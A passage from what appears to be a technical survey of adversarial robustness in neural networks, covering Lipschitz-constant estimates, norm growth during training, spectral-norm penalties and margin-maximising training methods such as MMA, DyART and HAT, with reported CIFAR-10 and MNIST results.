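Weng and colleagues also proposed a second-order score for twice-differentiable networks, which uses the gradient at the image and a limit on how fast the gradient can change. Let γ be the lead at the image, b the gradient norm there and a the largest norm of the matrix of second derivatives in the ball. After a perturbation of length r, the lead is at least γ − br − ar²/2, which stays positive up to

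r = (−b + √(b² + 2aγ))/a.

On a CIFAR-10 network with smooth activations, the average second-order score for random targets was 0.036, compared with 0.049 for the original score and an attack distance of 0.264. For runner-up targets, the second-order score was slightly higher than the original, at 0.026 against 0.024. The second-order method also relies on sampling, so Goodfellow's objection applies to it too.

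### Slopes on and off the training data

Measurements at individual points can also show where in the input space a network is sensitive. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained a 20-layer ReLU network on MNIST 128 times and measured the Jacobian along closed curves through the input space. Some curves were random ellipses far from any real image, while others passed through three training images, either of the same digit or of different digits.

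The Frobenius norm of the network's Jacobian J at a data point measures average rather than worst-case sensitivity to small input changes. If each input coordinate receives independent noise of small variance ε, the expected squared change in the output is approximately ε‖J‖_F².

The norm fell sharply near the training images and stayed roughly level along the random ellipses. Between training images, the norm was higher when the images showed different digits. The ReLUs also switched on or off less often near the training images.

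Novak and colleagues differentiated the softmax probabilities, which can saturate. They showed that, assuming the logits' slopes are similar everywhere, the gradient norm of the true class's probability p is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Some of the drop in gradient norm near training images may therefore reflect confident predictions rather than flatter logits. The switching of ReLUs does not depend on the softmax, but it measures how often the slope changes rather than how steep it is.

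Their larger experiment included 2,160 networks that classified all CIFAR-10 training images correctly. Those with a smaller average Jacobian norm on test images tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. The Jacobian norm of the logits predicted test performance less well. The number of ReLU switches did not generally correlate with this gap across networks of different sizes.

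For single images, a small norm did not guarantee a correct prediction. The images with the largest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. This is because the factor p(1 − p) is as small at p = 0.01 as at p = 0.99. Novak and colleagues distinguished their average-case measurements from work on adversarial examples, which concerns specific perturbations.

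Later work extended both measurements. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) finds that sensitivity to random input noise also predicts test loss in convolutional networks, even when measured before training. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reports that the output's total variation can rise late in training while the local density of linear regions falls. The paper attributes the rise to larger Lipschitz constants in the later layers, but it estimates these constants by multiplying the weight matrices and ignoring the ReLUs. This method would give 0 for ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

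### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Verified local bounds can now be close to exact in very small regions. In one test of *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, the simplest bound, valid for the whole input region, was about 3 × 10^10. The more accurate version of the algorithm gave a much lower bound once the radius had shrunk to 1/25, and the faster version did so at 1/125. The true local constant lies between the verified bound and the gradient norm at the centre, so when the two are close, they determine it almost exactly.

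Sampling remains useful as a starting point for exact methods. *ExLipBaB* (2026), which computes exact constants for small networks, evaluated gradients on a grid of five million points before its main search. For a network with 11 inputs, this took 5.66 seconds and gave a lower bound of 1.629, but it reduced the main search by only one subproblem. Even with so few inputs, a grid of five million points has only about four points along each axis.

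Khan and colleagues sample points near the training images by adding Gaussian noise, and during training they penalise the network whenever the ratio of output change to input change exceeds a chosen L. Their best model kept about 52.9% accuracy on MNIST under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.20, while the models without the penalty almost completely failed. They call this robustness empirical rather than certified because they check the constraint only at random samples. Such checks can miss much steeper directions, since by the 1/√d argument the worst slope for an MNIST image can be up to about 28 times the slope in a typical random direction.

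Measurements on large language models are even more local. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) perturbs the vectors that represent the input text and computes ‖J(x)v‖, the rate of change in one chosen direction v. It does not use the Jacobian's spectral norm, which it describes as often too pessimistic for such networks. The directional rate never exceeds the spectral norm, so it can understate the model's sensitivity in the direction an attacker would choose. *Chaos in reason* (2026) computes exact spectral norms for parts of a trained language model that process each token (a word or piece of a word) separately, because the Jacobian for a whole text would not fit in memory. Multiplying these norms would ignore the alignment between layers, as the product bound does. Both methods measure sensitivity at the points tested but do not bound it around them.

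### Choosing a measurement

An attack can prove that an input is vulnerable by finding a single adversarial example, however poor the search. Proving that no adversarial example exists within a given distance requires a verified bound or an exhaustive search. For the same input, the attack gives an upper bound on the margin and verification gives a lower bound. In the one-dimensional example, the verified radius is 0.02 and the refined attack distance is 0.03, so the margin lies between them.

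For a network too large to verify, CLEVER can supplement an attack because its score does not depend on how well the attack searches. The estimate has failed for an image if the score is above the attack distance, while a lower score is consistent with the attack but does not certify robustness. The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian is suited to measuring sensitivity to small random noise, for which the average direction matters more than the worst one.

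## How layer norms grow in training, and whether large norms hurt

In Khromov and Singh's experiments, the product of the layer norms kept growing during training. One cause is that scaling up a correct classifier's logits always lowers the usual training loss. This can leave the decision boundary unchanged, so large norms alone are weak evidence of vulnerability.

### A loss without a minimum

The cross-entropy loss on an image x with true class y is

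ln(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(F_j(x) − F_y(x))).

If the prediction is correct, every exponent in the loss is negative, and multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 makes each one more negative. With two classes, doubling the logits to raise the margin from 3 to 6 cuts the loss from 0.049 to 0.0025. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, scaling up the logits always lowers the loss, which approaches zero only as the logits approach infinity.

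A model with a single weight w and loss e^(−w) shows how fast this growth is. This loss behaves like cross-entropy at large margins. Gradient descent with very small steps increases w at the rate e^(−w), so after time t, starting from zero, w = ln(1 + t) and the loss is 1/(1 + t). Between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, the loss falls a thousandfold but w only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that linear classifiers behave the same way on linearly separable data, meaning data that some linear classifier gets entirely right. The weight vector after t steps is

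w(t) = ŵ · ln t + a remainder that grows far more slowly,

where ŵ points in the direction that puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. The exponential in the loss explains this direction. As the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the gradient, and each step moves the boundary away from them. The direction converges very slowly, with an error of about 1/ln t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly increasing the norm while slowly rotating the direction.

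Soudry and colleagues saw similar growth in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5, about 2.2 for each doubling of training time. The error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Error and loss can move in opposite directions because larger logits raise the loss on every image the network still gets wrong.

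The theorem applies to a single trained layer if the ReLUs eventually stop switching on and off, but it does not cover whole deep networks. The lack of a finite minimum also cannot be the only cause of norm growth, because Khromov and Singh found that norms also grew in training with squared error, which can have a finite minimum.

### Scaling all the weights

Suppose a network consists of k layers of weights with ReLUs between them and no offsets. For any c > 0, ReLU(cu) = c · ReLU(u), so multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output of the first layer by c, that of the second by c², and so on. If θ stands for all the weights, then

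F(cθ; x) = c^k · F(θ; x).

A network with this property is homogeneous of degree k. Multiplying all its weights by c also multiplies the difference between the logits at any two inputs, and therefore the Lipschitz constant, by c^k. In a five-layer network, doubling all the weights multiplies the logits, the logit margins, the Lipschitz constant and the product bound by 32. The certified radius and the true distance to the boundary stay the same, as they do when only the last layer is rescaled. Networks with offsets can scale the same way if the offsets in layer j are multiplied by c^j.

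Training also changes the direction of the weights, which can move the boundary. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, separated the two effects by dividing the smallest logit margin on the training set by ‖θ‖^k, where ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean norm of all the weights together. This normalised margin does not depend on c. They proved that, once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. Meanwhile ‖θ‖ grows like (ln t)^(1/k), so the logits grow like ln t, as in the linear case.

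For fully connected ReLU networks, the normalised margin is a lower bound on the distance from any training image to the boundary, because when ‖θ‖ = 1 no layer norm exceeds 1, and so the product of the layer norms doesn't either. After 10,000 epochs on MNIST, the normalised margin was only about 0.00018 with a constant step size and about 0.0012 with steps that grew as the loss fell. Lyu and Li also observed that Euclidean robustness improved noticeably with longer training, on both training and test images, while the norms were growing.

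For ReLU networks, however, the theorem assumes infinitely small steps, and the direction it predicts satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin but may not attain the maximum.

### Margins divided by layer norms

Two years earlier, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, had divided margins by the layers' spectral norms for a different purpose, to bound the error on new images. For any γ > 0, their bound on the test error is the share of the n training images with a logit margin of at most γ, plus a small sampling term, plus a term that, up to logarithmic factors, is

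‖X‖₂ · R/(γn), with R = (Π_i ‖W_i‖) · (Σ_i (r_i/‖W_i‖)^(2/3))^(3/2).

Here ‖X‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training images, and r_i is the sum of the lengths of the rows of W_i. The first factor of R is the product bound. Rescaling the weights does not change the second factor.

Without the norms, such a bound would be false. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives a version with γ but no weight norms and notes that rescaling breaks it. Multiplying the weights by a large enough c pushes every positive training margin above any chosen γ, so the bound could be made arbitrarily small without changing the test errors. Dividing by R prevents this because R and the margins both grow by a factor of c^k.

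Bartlett and colleagues tested the idea by training AlexNet on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones, which a network can memorise but cannot predict for new images. The raw logit margins were similar in both cases, but the normalised margins (the raw margins divided by R) were clearly smaller with random labels. The product of the spectral norms was also larger with random labels. It kept growing after the gap between training and test error had levelled off, while the normalised margins stabilised. The normalised margins were much larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 they were about as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels.

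A large product of layer norms can therefore be informative if the margins do not grow with it. The normalised margin is the certified radius from the product bound, apart from the second factor of R and a constant for each dataset. Random labels often put similar images in different classes, which plausibly forces the network to change its output more steeply between them.

Bartlett and colleagues also added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, which changed the predictions for 5.86% of the 100 images with the lowest margins and 0.04% of high-margin images. This fits the earlier evidence that logit margins can rank images within one network.

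### Weight decay and spectral-norm penalties

Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so the loss has a minimum at finite weights. In the single-weight model, adding λw²/2 means the weight stops growing where e^(−w) = λw. This gives w = 5.84 for λ = 0.0005 and w = 3.93 for λ = 0.005, so a penalty ten times as strong reduces the weight by only a third. In Bartlett and colleagues' experiments, weight decay had no visible effect on the normalised margins, as one would expect if it mainly changes the scale of the weights.

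To penalise the layer norms directly, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, added

(λ/2) · Σ_i ‖W_i‖²

to the loss. The squared weights of a matrix sum to the same total as its squared singular values, so weight decay shrinks the matrix in every direction. The spectral penalty shrinks only the direction that the matrix stretches most. Its gradient is σ_1·u_1·v_1ᵀ, where σ_1 is the largest singular value and u_1 and v_1 are the corresponding output and input directions. One step of power iteration per training step estimated all three well enough. For convolutions, they used the reshaped filter matrix, whose norm can be lower than the layer's true norm.

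The penalty helped most with large batches of 4,096 images. A densely connected network trained this way reached 69.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 67.1% under weight decay and 63.9% with neither. With batches of 64, weight decay did slightly better, reaching 71.8% against 70.9% for the penalty. Yoshida and Miyato proposed the penalty to reduce sensitivity to perturbations, but they measured these accuracies on unmodified images.

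### From large norms to low robustness

Liang and Huang, in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (AAAI 2021), examined the argument for such penalties directly. They set it out as a chain of four steps:

1. Large layer norms give the network a large global Lipschitz constant.
2. A large global constant means a large local constant around the data.
3. A large local constant makes the output change so sharply near an image that the prediction changes.
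4. These changes of prediction reduce robust accuracy.

They argue that the chain breaks at the first two steps. Their first proposition is that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large norms in every layer and a Lipschitz constant of zero. For example, if the first layer is diag(1000, 0) and the second is diag(0, 1000), the second layer multiplies the only nonzero coordinate by zero, so the output is always zero.

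The second proposition assumes that images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart. A network can then have a robust accuracy of 100% against perturbations of size ε and a Lipschitz constant above any chosen number. To prove this, Liang and Huang take a network that classifies the data robustly and also outputs, to within 0.1, −1.1 on one box and 0.1 on another, both well away from the data. Its output therefore changes by at least 1 between the boxes. Moving the boxes closer together makes the slope there as steep as desired, with no effect near the data.

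Homogeneity also invalidates the third step, because the local Lipschitz constant can be large while the logit margin is even larger. These examples prove that a network can have large norms and still be robust, but not how often trained networks have both.

### Penalties tested on CIFAR-10

Liang and Huang therefore trained four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 using three methods of limiting layer norms: weight decay, singular value clipping, and their own method, norm decay. Singular value clipping caps the singular values of the convolutions at a chosen limit. Norm decay adds β times the average layer norm to the loss, using the operator norm for either ℓ1 or ℓ∞ perturbations. The ℓ∞ norm of a convolution is the largest sum of absolute filter weights for any output channel, and computing it was up to 14,000 times faster than computing the spectral norm by power iteration.

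They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. It was essentially zero for every network at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and at 4/255, so they compared the methods at 1/255. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for the strongest version of each method in their main comparison, and for the best of all 16 settings.

| Network | No penalty | Weight decay, 10⁻² | Clipping at 0.5 | ℓ1 norm decay, 10⁻² | ℓ∞ norm decay, 10⁻² | Best of 16 settings |
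|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 24.5 | 20.0 | 43.2 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 23.5 | 30.5 | 33.6 | 28.6 | 38.2 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 23.7 | 27.7 | 29.2 | 23.2 | 34.3 |

With the strongest penalties, robust accuracy was lower than without a penalty in all 16 results, by 1.8 to 17 percentage points. Weight decay of 10⁻² lowered robust accuracy by 3.9 to 12.2 points across the four networks, but raised accuracy on unmodified images in all of them, by 1.1 to 1.8 points. Liang and Huang suggest that limiting the norms leaves the network less freedom to be smooth near the data. They did not measure local Lipschitz constants in these networks, so this remains a hypothesis.

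Milder settings sometimes helped. Clipping ResNet-18's singular values at 1.5 raised its robust accuracy from 37.0% to 43.2% and its ordinary accuracy from 93.2% to 94.2%. Picking the best of 16 settings exaggerates such gains, since some would appear by chance. But some results from still stronger settings, in the appendix to the preprint, *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020), also don't fit the trend. Clipping at 0.1 gave ResNet-18 its highest robust accuracy, 44.1%. An ℓ1 norm decay of 10⁻¹ gave SENet-18 its highest, 42.3%, although its ordinary accuracy fell to 78.0%. The results are better evidence that shrinking layer norms is an unreliable defence than that it does harm.

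### Batch normalisation

These penalties also did not limit the growth of batch normalisation, which divides each channel by its standard deviation σ and multiplies it by a learned factor g. After training, σ is fixed, so the layer stretches its input by up to the largest value of |g|/σ. If the preceding convolution's weights shrink tenfold, σ also shrinks tenfold and the stretch grows tenfold, so the output stays the same. A penalty on the convolutions alone can therefore fall without changing the function the network computes.

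In the appendix, Liang and Huang report that the norms of the batch normalisation layers grew enormously in some of the penalised networks, which they interpret as compensation. They then repeated the norm decay experiments with these norms capped at 5. With an ℓ1 norm decay of 10⁻⁴, robust accuracy was 64.9% for VGG-11, 37.9% for ResNet-18, 34.1% for SENet-18 and 33.4% for RegNetX-200MF. Only VGG-11 differed from its unpenalised version by more than two points. With a decay of 10⁻², ResNet-18 did no better than chance even on unmodified images. The cap limits compensation only partly, since eighteen layers that can each stretch their input by a factor of 5 can together stretch it by a factor of about 4 × 10¹².

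### Layer norms after adversarial training

Liang and Huang also compared ordinary networks with networks made more robust by three methods: adversarial training with PGD, adversarial logit pairing, and TRADES, which penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images. The robust networks had similar or larger layer norms than the ordinary networks, with especially large norms in ResNet-18 and SENet-18.

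This is strong evidence that robustness does not require small layer norms, but it does not show that the Lipschitz constant is irrelevant. The comparison uses the norms of separate layers and does not divide by the logit margins. A robust network could have larger norms because its weights have a larger scale, or because its layers are less well aligned.

### Soft penalties and hard constraints

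None of these experiments contradicts the inequality between the margin and the Lipschitz constant. A soft penalty increases the training loss when norms are large, but it doesn't guarantee a bound on the whole network's constant. Guaranteeing one requires a hard constraint that covers every layer, including batch normalisation and skip connections. If the constant is at most 1, every image x has an input margin of at least M(x)/√2.

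The guarantee is useful only if the logit margins are large enough. A perturbation of 8/255 in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values has a Euclidean length of 1.74, so a 1-Lipschitz network needs a logit margin of about 2.46 to guarantee that its prediction won't change. Liang and Huang attacked a published network with norm-constrained layers using perturbations of up to 8/255 per value, and its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 8.4%. The best adversarially trained networks at the time had a robust accuracy of about 59.5%.

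They attribute the loss of accuracy to limited expressive power, and note that no function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can fit 1/x between 0.5 and 1, where the slope reaches 4 in magnitude. That argument applies to regression, where the output must match a given value, but dividing all of a classifier's logits by 4 changes none of its predictions.

The same difference may help explain a more favourable result for penalties. In *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) trained regression networks with one hidden layer and penalised the square of the LipSDP bound, which covers the whole network. They fixed the output weights and the pattern of active ReLUs on the training data, which makes the remaining problem convex, and found its global minimum. When the method starts from an already trained network, it never increases the penalised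 loss. On certain datasets, the resulting networks were more accurate and more robust to PGD attacks.

In regression, the target values fix the scale of the output, so a network cannot reduce the penalty by shrinking its outputs without fitting the data less well. Halving the hidden weights and doubling the output weights does not reduce the penalty either, because it changes the layer norms but not the function or its LipSDP bound. The result suggests that a penalty can improve robustness when it acts on a fairly tight bound for the whole function. It does not show whether the same would work for deep image classifiers, for which LipSDP takes too much computation.

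## Training for distance to the decision boundary

Training can increase a network's input margins only by moving the decision boundary away from the images, whereas it can lower the layer norms or the cross-entropy loss without moving the boundary. *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (2021), a survey, notes that enlarging the margins in a hidden layer does not necessarily enlarge the input margins, because the preceding layers distort distances.

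Let g(x) be the score of the true class minus the highest score among the other classes. The input margin R is the length of the shortest perturbation δ for which g(x + δ) = 0. Increasing R by gradient descent requires its derivative with respect to the weights. This derivative is hard to obtain because R is found by searching over all directions, and the weights affect it only through the condition g(x + δ) = 0.

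### The linearised margin

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, replaced the network with its linear approximation at the image. For small δ, the lead of the true class y over class j changes by about ⟨∇F_y − ∇F_j, δ⟩. By Hölder's inequality, the shortest δ that cancels the lead then has ℓp length

d_j(x) = (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / ‖∇F_y(x) − ∇F_j(x)‖_q,

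where ℓq is the dual norm. Their loss is max(0, γ − d_j(x)), the amount by which the estimated margin falls short of a target γ, and they take the sum or the maximum over the rival classes. A misclassified image has a negative d_j, so its penalty also includes the distance back to the boundary.

Like DeepFool's first step, this estimate goes wrong when the slope changes before the boundary. A loss built on it can even reward a harmful training step. Suppose a network with one input has the lead

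g(x) = 1 − x − 9 · ReLU(x − 0.1),

and a training image lies at x = 0. The lead falls at a rate of 1 until x = 0.1 and then at a rate of 10, so it reaches zero at x = 0.19. The linearised margin is 1. Now suppose a training step changes the lead to 2 − x − 39 · ReLU(x − 0.1). The linearised margin doubles to 2, but the boundary moves in from 0.19 to 0.1475. The loss has improved, and the image is easier to attack.

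Elsayed and colleagues made a second approximation to save computation. The denominator of d_j is already a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives. They instead treated the denominator as a constant in each backward pass and recomputed it in the next forward pass, which made little difference to accuracy on MNIST. But with the denominator held constant, the weights move in the direction that raises the logit lead. Training then favors larger logits, because the gradient leaves out the matching growth in the denominator.

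Applying the loss to hidden layers as well as the input worked better than applying it to the input alone. On ImageNet, accuracy under the fast gradient sign method with a perturbation size of 0.1 rose from 33% to 44%. The strongest attack reported in the main experiments was an iterated version of the same method.

In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) tested the input-only version against stronger attacks. They trained VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and allowed ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Under APGD-CE, an improved PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss, accuracy was 14.3% with the input-only version and zero with ordinary training. Under AutoAttack, which includes APGD-CE, accuracy was zero with both.

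Brooks and colleagues then added two features of a later method, an initial period of ordinary training and an exponential penalty on small margins. Accuracy rose to 49.3% under APGD-CE but was only 0.13% under AutoAttack. They consider both additions beneficial to robustness, but the AutoAttack result seems inconsistent with that, since almost every image still had an adversarial example within the budget. The gap between the two attacks looks like gradient masking, perhaps from inflated logits as in defensive distillation, though they did not test this.

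### Moving the nearest boundary point

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, a way to increase the true margin without a formula for it. The method finds the boundary point x̂ nearest to the image and changes the weights so that the true class scores highest there.

A small enough gradient step that raises the lead at x̂ moves the boundary further from the image if x̂ is the only nearest boundary point and the lead varies smoothly with the weights. Before the step, the lead is zero at x̂ and positive everywhere else in the ball of radius R around the image, including its surface. The step raises the lead at x̂ and at points close to it. In the rest of the ball, the lead exceeds some positive minimum, so a small enough step leaves it positive. The true class then leads throughout the ball, and the nearest boundary point must be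 further away than R.

The size of the gain depends on the slope at the boundary. If a step raises the lead at x̂ by a small amount a, the boundary retreats by about a divided by the slope. In the example, the slope at 0.19 is 10, and adding 0.1 to the lead everywhere moves the boundary to 0.20. In general, with θ for the weights,

∇_θ R = ∇_θ g(x̂) / ‖∇_x g(x̂)‖_q.

Ding and colleagues derived a version for smooth norms. Xu, Sun and colleagues derived this one, which also covers ℓ∞, in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). It resembles the linearised margin but uses the slope at the boundary instead of at the image. The harmful step in the example lowers the lead at 0.19 from 0 to −1.7, so a loss computed at that point would have risen.

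Each training step of MMA works as follows:

1. Separate the batch into images the network gets right and images it gets wrong.
2. For each correct image, run PGD with that image's last recorded margin as the budget, then search along the direction found until the lead is zero.
3. If the distance is below a limit d_max, add the boundary point to the batch with the true label.
4. Update the weights using the cross-entropy loss, with weights of one third on the correct images and two thirds on their boundary points. Wrongly classified images keep their full loss.

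Ding and colleagues kept the unmodified images in the loss because, without them, the loss around each image became so flat that PGD was less effective at finding the boundary. Even with them, PGD may find a boundary point other than the nearest one, in which case the proof no longer guarantees a larger margin.

### What a fixed budget does to margins

Standard adversarial training uses the same budget ε for every image. Ding and colleagues analysed how this affects margins when the loss is the negative of the lead. If ε equals an image's margin, a successful training step increases the margin. If ε is smaller, the step increases a lower bound on the margin, which is the distance at which the lead falls to some positive value. If ε is larger, the step increases only an upper bound on the margin, so the boundary can move closer to the image while the training loss falls.

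Of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 37.8% had ℓ2 margins below 0.05 at the end of adversarial training with a fixed perturbation budget of 2.5, compared with 20.4% under MMA with d_max = 3. Fixed-budget training also pushed some margins beyond 2.5. With an ℓ∞ budget of 24/255, fixed-budget training failed, reaching only 10.9% accuracy on unmodified images, about the same as guessing. Growing the budget from zero over 50 epochs raised this accuracy to 58.4%, as the analysis would suggest.

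The main comparison tested each network with PGD attacks and with attacks transferred from other networks. With d_max = 32/255, MMA had a robust accuracy of 47.2% against attacks of size 8/255, compared with 46.5% for training with a fixed budget of 8/255. At 16/255, the figures were 18.9% and 12.3%. Accuracy on unmodified images was similar, at 84.4% and 85.1%. TRADES did better than both at 8/255, with 52.9%.

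### The speed of the boundary

Xu and colleagues used the margin gradient to measure what a training step does to each image. If the weights change at the rate θ′, the boundary moves away from the image at the speed

s(x) = ⟨∇_θ g(x̂), θ′⟩ / ‖∇_x g(x̂)‖_q,

and a negative speed means that it is approaching. They applied one step of adversarial training to two partly trained ResNet-18 networks, one with ordinary and one with adversarial training behind it. Of the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, the boundary approached 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second, although these same images had determined the step. All images share the same weights, so a change that helps one can harm another.

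Their method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), adds to the cross-entropy loss a penalty h(R) on each correctly classified image:

h(R) = exp(−αR)/α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

The penalty's slope has size exp(−αR), so images near the boundary get more weight. With the published CIFAR-10 settings, α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255, the weight falls only from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 at the cutoff. Most of the priority for vulnerable images must therefore come from ignoring images beyond the cutoff.

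DyART finds boundary points with FAB, which normally needs a separate gradient for every rival class. Xu and colleagues replaced the highest rival logit with a smooth maximum over all the rival logits, so the computation per search step no longer grows with the number of classes. The resulting "soft" boundary is slightly closer to the image than the real one. In the network that had received ordinary training, among images with margins below 4/255, a DyART step reduced the share with approaching boundaries from 29.2% to 15.3%.

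The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a 28-layer wide residual network. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ perturbations, and all figures are percentages. GAIRAT and MAIL, described below, reweight the training images.

| Method | Unmodified images | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, fixed budget | 85.65 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 21.59 |
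| MMA | 83.22 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 13.78 |
| GAIRAT | 86.59 | 64.64 | 38.16 | 7.55 |
| MAIL with TRADES | 83.96 | 69.11 | 50.14 | 16.98 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 20.79 |

DyART gained 1.5 points over fixed-budget training at 8/255 and 4.7 points at 16/255, with almost the same accuracy on unmodified images. MMA did worse than fixed-budget training at every budget, including 16/255, where it had led in Ding and colleagues' tests. Xu and colleagues tuned every method for 8/255, which may have put MMA at a disadvantage at other budgets, but MMA was also 9 points behind at 8/255.

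In Brooks and colleagues' experiments, DyART was the only method with substantial robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at 33.2%. Its accuracy on unmodified images was 72.8%, compared with 89.2% for ordinary training. Elsayed and colleagues' loss had zero robust accuracy, even when margins were measured with FAB instead of the linear formula. Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART does better because its margin gradient is more accurate. That is plausible, but they did not test the effect of adding the gradient alone, and they did not compare DyART with fixed-budget adversarial training.

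### Reweighting images by their margins

Another approach takes less computation. It keeps the perturbation budget fixed and gives images near the decision boundary more weight in the loss. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), or GAIRAT, estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting the PGD steps needed to change its prediction.

GAIRAT's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.8% under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the logits by 10 before the softmax when computing the attack, and accuracy fell to 43.9%. A network with standard adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 46.7%, and multiplying its logits by 10 only weakened the attack.

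Hitaj and colleagues call this a subtle form of gradient masking. One likely mechanism is the reverse of what happens in defensive distillation. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss weights each incorrect class by its softmax probability. If the logits of two other classes are 0.5 and 1.0 below that of the true class, their weights differ by a factor of only 1.6, so the attack pushes towards both. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the factor to about 150, and the attack concentrates on the closer class.

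The AutoAttack result in the table is even worse, at 38.2%. MAIL weights images by their logit margins instead of by step counts. Logit margins rank images fairly well in most adversarially trained networks, but adding MAIL to TRADES lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 by about 4 points.

### Can margins be too large?

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) argue in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* that adversarial training enlarges margins more than necessary in some adversarial directions, which lowers accuracy. Their method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), creates a second training example, called a helper, for each adversarial example x + δ. *HALO* (2025) describes the helper as lying at x + 2δ and labelled with the prediction of an ordinary, non-robust network at x + δ, which is usually wrong. The network being trained therefore learns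 to predict the true class at x + δ and usually a different class at x + 2δ, which tends to keep the boundary from moving beyond x + 2δ.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable gain in accuracy without a loss of robustness. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with HAT reaches 84.9% accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images and 49.1% under AutoAttack. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) makes the same diagnosis as Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli and also aims for smaller margins.

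More recent results fit the claim. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares two versions of ReBAT, a variant of adversarial training. Raising the perturbation budget to 10/255 partway through training lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 82.1% to 77.6% but barely changed accuracy under AutoAttack, which went from 50.7% to 50.9%.

But whether a margin is excessive depends on the perturbations the network will face. Most evaluations use a budget of 8/255, so a margin beyond that doesn't improve measured robustness, though it would help against perturbations of 12/255. With a budget of 8/255, a HAT helper can differ from the original image by up to 16/255 per pixel, which rarely changes what a person sees. HAT therefore gains accuracy partly by training the network to make mistakes just outside the tested range.

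*Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports the opposite problem with ordinary training. It presents evidence that deep networks increase their minimum margin during training but reduce their average margin, which harms robustness, and it proposes a penalty that raises the average. The two claims are compatible because they concern different networks.

### Maximising a certified margin

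All of these methods rely on an estimate that can be larger than the true margin. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, trained for a guaranteed lower bound instead:

r(x) = min over j ≠ y of (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / L_yj,

where L_yj is an upper bound on the global Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two logits. Only the denominator differs from the linearised margin, but it makes the result safe. In the one-dimensional example, the steepest slope is 10 before the harmful step and 40 after it, so r falls from 0.1 to 0.05, correctly showing that the guarantee has weakened. The training loss combines cross-entropy with a penalty on small values of a smooth version of r, and it needs no attack.

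The product bound would make r needlessly small, so Fazlyab and colleagues developed a tighter bound called LipLT. It splits each ReLU into a linear part and a remainder, ReLU(u) = u/2 + |u|/2. For a network with one hidden layer, this gives

L ≤ ½‖W_2 W_1‖ + ½‖W_2‖ · ‖W_1‖,

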